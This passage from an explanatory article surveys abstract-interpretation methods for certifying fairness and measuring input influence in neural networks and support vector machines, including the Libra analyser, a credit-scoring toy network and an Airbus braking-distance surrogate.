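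The proof also covers only runs that end, and it applies to a translated version of the library. The team used the tool Ghidra to turn the machine code into a more readable form, then rewrote parts that TimeSec could not handle. Any mistake in this translation could invalidate the result for the original code. Mazzucato and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the translation and on measuring time in loop rounds. They propose counting machine instructions instead, which would detect the extra multiplication, and extending the analysis to low-level code to avoid the translation.

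## From programs to trained models: fairness checks and explanations

Mazzucato, Campion and Urban tested their 2024 analysis only on ordinary programs, including one written by a language model. They leave a quantitative fairness measure for neural networks to future work. In her 2025 defence slides, Urban still lists her checks on neural networks separately from quantitative usage, under which she cites only the two 2024 papers on programs.

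Urban's work on neural networks, which began in 2020, starts from the yes-or-no question of whether a model uses an input. It still produces a number, because it measures how much of the input space the answer is yes for.

### Fairness as an unused input

A classifier satisfies dependency fairness if changing only a sensitive feature, such as age, never changes its decision. A trained network has this property exactly when it does not use the feature, by the 2018 definition of use. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2020), Urban, Christakis and colleagues point out that checking this property does not require knowing the correct decisions.

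Their example is a toy network that approves or denies credit based on the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled to between 0 and 1. It has two hidden layers of two units each, computes one score for approval and one for denial, and chooses the decision with the higher score. For an amount of 0.75, the network denies the youngest applicant and approves the oldest, so it is biased by age.

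### How Libra finds the bias

The team's analyser, Libra, handles networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive (the unit is active) or outputs zero otherwise (the unit is inactive). Once we know which units are active, the network reduces to linear formulas, and linear inequalities can describe exactly which inputs lead to each decision. But each unit doubles the number of combinations of active and inactive units to consider, so a network with 12 units has 4,096 combinations.

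Libra therefore runs a cheap forward analysis first, to rule out most combinations:

1. It computes the possible values of every unit for the whole input space. If too many units could be either active or inactive, it halves the space and tries again on each part. It stops splitting when a part reaches a minimum width, and leaves out parts that are still too complicated.
2. If all inputs in a part lead to the same decision, the part is fair and needs no further work.
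3. Libra groups the remaining parts by activation pattern, which records the units that are always active, always inactive or undetermined.
4. For each pattern, a backward analysis starts from each decision and computes the inputs that lead to it. It only has to try both states for the undetermined units.
5. Libra drops the sensitive feature from the resulting regions and checks whether regions for different decisions overlap. An overlap means that two applicants who differ only in that feature get different decisions.

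The analysis never splits on the sensitive feature, because doing so could hide its influence. The last two steps closely resemble the 2024 method, but use decisions instead of output buckets. The backward step is exact here, whereas Impatto's could only approximate division and many loops. An overlap therefore proves bias.

In *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Mazzucato and Urban (2021) work through the credit network with a limit of two undetermined units and a minimum width of 0.25. Three units are undetermined for the whole input space, so Libra halves the range of amounts. This leaves one undetermined unit between 0 and 0.5 and three between 0.5 and 1. Splitting the upper half leaves two between 0.5 and 0.75 and three between 0.75 and 1. The range from 0.75 to 1 has reached the minimum width, so Libra would skip it and analyse only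 75 percent of the space. The 2021 version can relax its own limits, and allowing three undetermined units lets it analyse the remaining quarter.

The backward analysis then proves the network fair for amounts up to 0.5 and finds bias from about 0.53 upwards. According to its weights, the network denies every request below 0.535 and approves every request above 0.993, whatever the applicant's age. Between these amounts, the decision depends on age. Mazzucato and Urban report that this region makes up 45.76 percent of the input space. In her habilitation, Urban gives about 47 percent because she counts everything above 0.53.

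### What the biased share measures

The Outcomes measure would provide very little information about this network, because a classifier with two possible decisions can only score 1 or 2. A network would score 2 whether its decision depended on age in one case out of a million or in half of all cases, while its biased share would differ.

Range can also grade a classifier if we apply it to the scores behind the decision. In the credit network, changing only the age can move the difference between the two scores by up to 0.88, while the difference varies by about 2.69 over all inputs. This measures how much age can affect the scores, but not how often it changes the decision. That also depends on how close the scores are to the decision threshold, so an input with a small effect on the scores may change more decisions than one with a large effect. A quantitative fairness measure could reasonably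 use either the size of the effect or how often the decision changes.

The 2021 paper reports the biased share of the input space for a network with 20 ReLU units, trained on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With gender as the sensitive feature, Libra analysed the entire input space and certified about 95 percent of it as fair. This took 1 hour and 12 minutes on 64 virtual processors with the best forward analysis, which runs three existing methods together and shares bounds between them. The simplest forward analysis, which tracks only the smallest and largest value of each unit, took three times as long.

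The remaining 5 percent is an estimate. Libra measures each biased region by the size of a box drawn around it, so the result depends on how the forward analysis split the space. For the same network, estimates ranged from 4.4 to 5.5 percent.

More importantly, Libra's percentages measure shares of the input space, not shares of people. Libra gives equal weight to every combination of inputs, including those that hardly anybody has. If every applicant requested less than half the maximum amount of credit, the bias found in 45.76 percent of the credit network's input space would affect no one.

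In *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines* (2024), Pal, Ranzato and colleagues count people instead, for support vector machines, an older type of classifier. For each person in a test set, they try to prove that the decision stays the same if only the person's gender changes, or if only numerical values change by up to 5 percent of their range. The share of successful proofs is a lower bound on the share of people treated fairly in this sense. A search for counterexamples gives an upper bound.

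For a linear model trained on the census data, both bounds are 91.6 percent. For a model with a polynomial formula, they are 0.03 and 89.5 percent, so the true figure could be anywhere in that wide range. These bounds are certified only for the people in the test set.

### The Airbus network and the limits of scale

Fairness analysis is also useful for systems that don't judge people. Airbus worked with Urban on neural networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance, as a faster substitute for a more computationally intensive calculation. The sensitive input is altitude. In her habilitation, Urban reports that she certified such a network, proving for example that the altitude at which it makes the estimate does not change the predicted risk of overrunning the runway, as long as the altitude is within the expected range.

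In the slides for *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* (2025), Urban explains the method on a smaller network that she labels a toy example. It has 12 ReLU units and six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. Its output is a recommendation to land if the predicted distance fits on the runway, and otherwise to go around for another attempt.

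This network fails the check. Urban's counterexample sets the other five inputs to extreme values and moves only the altitude from its lowest to its highest value. With the weights on the slides, the predicted distance rises from about 1,656 to 1,864.15, which exceeds the runway length of 1,864 by 0.15, so the recommendation changes from landing to going around. Elsewhere in the talk, Urban sets the runway length to 2,500, which is long enough for both distances. The altitude changes the distance by about 208 in either case. Range applied to the distance would detect this influence regardless of the runway length, while dependency fairness detects it only when it changes the decision.

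Libra can analyse the whole input space of this network in about two seconds. Larger networks are much harder, as the figures in Urban's defence slides show:

| ReLU units | Share of whole input space analysed | Time | Time to analyse 1% of the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 61.3% | 10 h 25 min | 4 min |
| 320 | 24.2% | 9 h 42 min | 21 min |
| 1,280 | 0% | over 13 h | 3 h 32 min |

These runs used one forward analysis, and a better one or a smarter way of splitting the inputs can help. But in her habilitation, Urban still puts the limit at networks with few inputs and hundreds of hidden units. Restricting the check to a small part of the input space makes larger networks feasible, but then the guarantee covers only that part.

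### The problem of proxies

One objection to dependency fairness is that it changes only the sensitive feature. If a lender removes ethnicity from its data but keeps postcodes, and ethnic groups tend to live in different areas, the network passes the check because it cannot use ethnicity directly. It may still reject applicants from one group far more often than those from another.

Dependency fairness rules out different treatment of otherwise identical applicants, but groups can still fare differently if their other characteristics differ, as in the postcode example. It is therefore not always stronger than group fairness, which compares how groups fare overall, although the slides for the 2020 paper describe it that way.

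Mazzucato and Urban offer a partial answer by letting the user choose which inputs count as sensitive, including indirectly sensitive ones. If the lender marks the postcode as sensitive, Libra checks whether changing it can alter a decision. But the lender has to recognise the proxy first, and the check then flags any use of the postcode, even for a legitimate reason such as flood risk. A proxy spread over many inputs is harder still to handle, because marking them all may leave the network nothing to base its decision on.

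Urban also proposes combining a fairness analysis of the model with a usage analysis of the code that prepares its data. This could reveal that the code computes a harmless-looking feature from ethnicity, but not that a postcode correlates with ethnicity, since the code doesn't compute one from the other.

### Scoring the inputs of a support vector machine

Fairness checks start with an input that somebody already suspects, whereas explanations are meant to identify which inputs matter. To do this, Pal and colleagues propose abstract feature importance, a score they compute from a support vector machine itself rather than from a dataset.

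A support vector machine compares a new input z with training examples xⱼ and adds up the results:

score(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ yⱼ k(xⱼ, z) − b

The sign of the score decides the class. Each yⱼ is the class of a training example, +1 or −1, and the weights wⱼ and the number b come from training. The kernel k measures similarity and can be linear, polynomial or a bell-shaped function of distance.

To compute the importance scores, the analysis represents the position of each input i within its range by a symbol εᵢ between −1 and 1. It then carries these symbols through the formula and obtains:

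a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ + aᵣεᵣ

The last term collects all the error from approximating non-linear operations. The importance of input i is |aᵢ|, the size of its coefficient. In the paper's simplest example, the score is 0.5x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so their importances are 0.5 and 1. For linear models, the importance is exactly half the Range of the input on the score, because moving εᵢ from −1 to 1 changes the score by 2|aᵢ|.

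With other kernels the connection no longer holds, because the definition of importance leaves out the error term. In another of the paper's examples, the score is 2x₁² + 2(2 + √2)x₂ + 1. When x₁ runs from −1 to 1, the importance of x₁ is zero, because the score falls on one half of the range and rises equally on the other. All of its influence ends up in the error term. But if x₂ is −0.2, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the score from −0.37 to 1.63 and changes the decision. An importance of zero therefore does not prove that an input has no influence, and importance is not a sound bound on influence, whereas Range is meant to be one.

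Its usefulness therefore has to be tested experimentally. Pal and colleagues trained nine models, using three kernels on each of three datasets about income, reoffending and credit. As a reference, they sampled thousands of points and counted how often changing one input altered the decision. They repeated this with changes of up to 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the input's range. They converted all scores to grades and compared them with those of permutation feature importance, a common method that shuffles one input's values across a dataset and measures how much accuracy falls.

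For seven of the nine models, the new grades were mostly closer to the reference than those from permutation importance. The two methods tied on one model, and permutation importance did better on another, a polynomial model that the analysis could describe only imprecisely. The new score was much faster to compute. For one of the income models, it took half a second, while permutation importance took seven hours.

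However, the choice of reference favours abstract feature importance. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy relies on an input, and an input can change many decisions without making them more accurate. The experiment shows that abstract feature importance is usually better at estimating how often changing an input alters decisions, which is also more relevant to fairness.

### Which inputs are enough?

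An abductive explanation of a single decision is a set of inputs whose values guarantee that decision, whatever the other inputs are. No input can be dropped from the set without losing the guarantee. In her defence slides, Urban places abductive explanations under explainability and quantitative usage under verification, although she derives both from the 2018 definition.

Changing one input at a time can give very different results from an abductive explanation. For example, a model might approve anyone with a high income or high savings. If an applicant has both, changing either one alone doesn't affect the decision, so neither seems to matter. But changing both does affect it, and an abductive explanation has to include one of them.

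To find such a set, Urban starts with all inputs fixed and releases them one at a time. If the analysis can prove that the decision stays the same, the input remains free. Otherwise, she fixes it again. In the braking-distance example with the altitude at its lowest value, she can release the other five inputs, so the explanation consists of the altitude alone. This is because the longest distance predicted at that altitude is about 1,656, well short of the 1,864 available.

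Less precise analyses cannot always prove that an input is safe to release, so they keep more of them:

| Analysis | Inputs kept |
|---|---|
| smallest and largest value of each unit | altitude, speed, slope |
| units expressed as formulas over the inputs | weight, altitude, speed; or altitude, speed, slope |
| linear upper and lower bounds for each unit | altitude, speed; or altitude, slope |
| exact answer | altitude |

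Two rows list alternatives because the result can depend on the order in which one releases the inputs. All of these sets guarantee the decision, so imprecision only makes them larger than necessary. A reader could still wrongly conclude from the first row that speed and slope helped determine the decision, when altitude alone determined it.

### Worst cases and averages

Many popular influence scores rely on sampling. Quantitative input influence replaces an input's value with random ones and estimates how much the results change on average. An input's Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average change it makes when inputs are added one by one in every possible order. These methods only require running the model, so they also work on networks far too large for Libra. But Pal and colleagues warn that SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, can give very different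 results depending on the dataset and can mislead when inputs are correlated.

An auditor investigating how much age affected last year's loan decisions would want an average over the people who applied. Worst-case measures could exaggerate that effect by including applicants who do not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

An auditor who must approve a model before anyone uses it faces a different problem, because future applicants may not resemble past ones. If all past requests to the toy credit network were for less than half the maximum amount, sampling from them would show no influence of age, but Libra would still find the bias at higher amounts. Sampling can prove that a model is biased by finding a single pair of applicants, but like the timing measurements on S2N-Bignum, it cannot rule the problem out.
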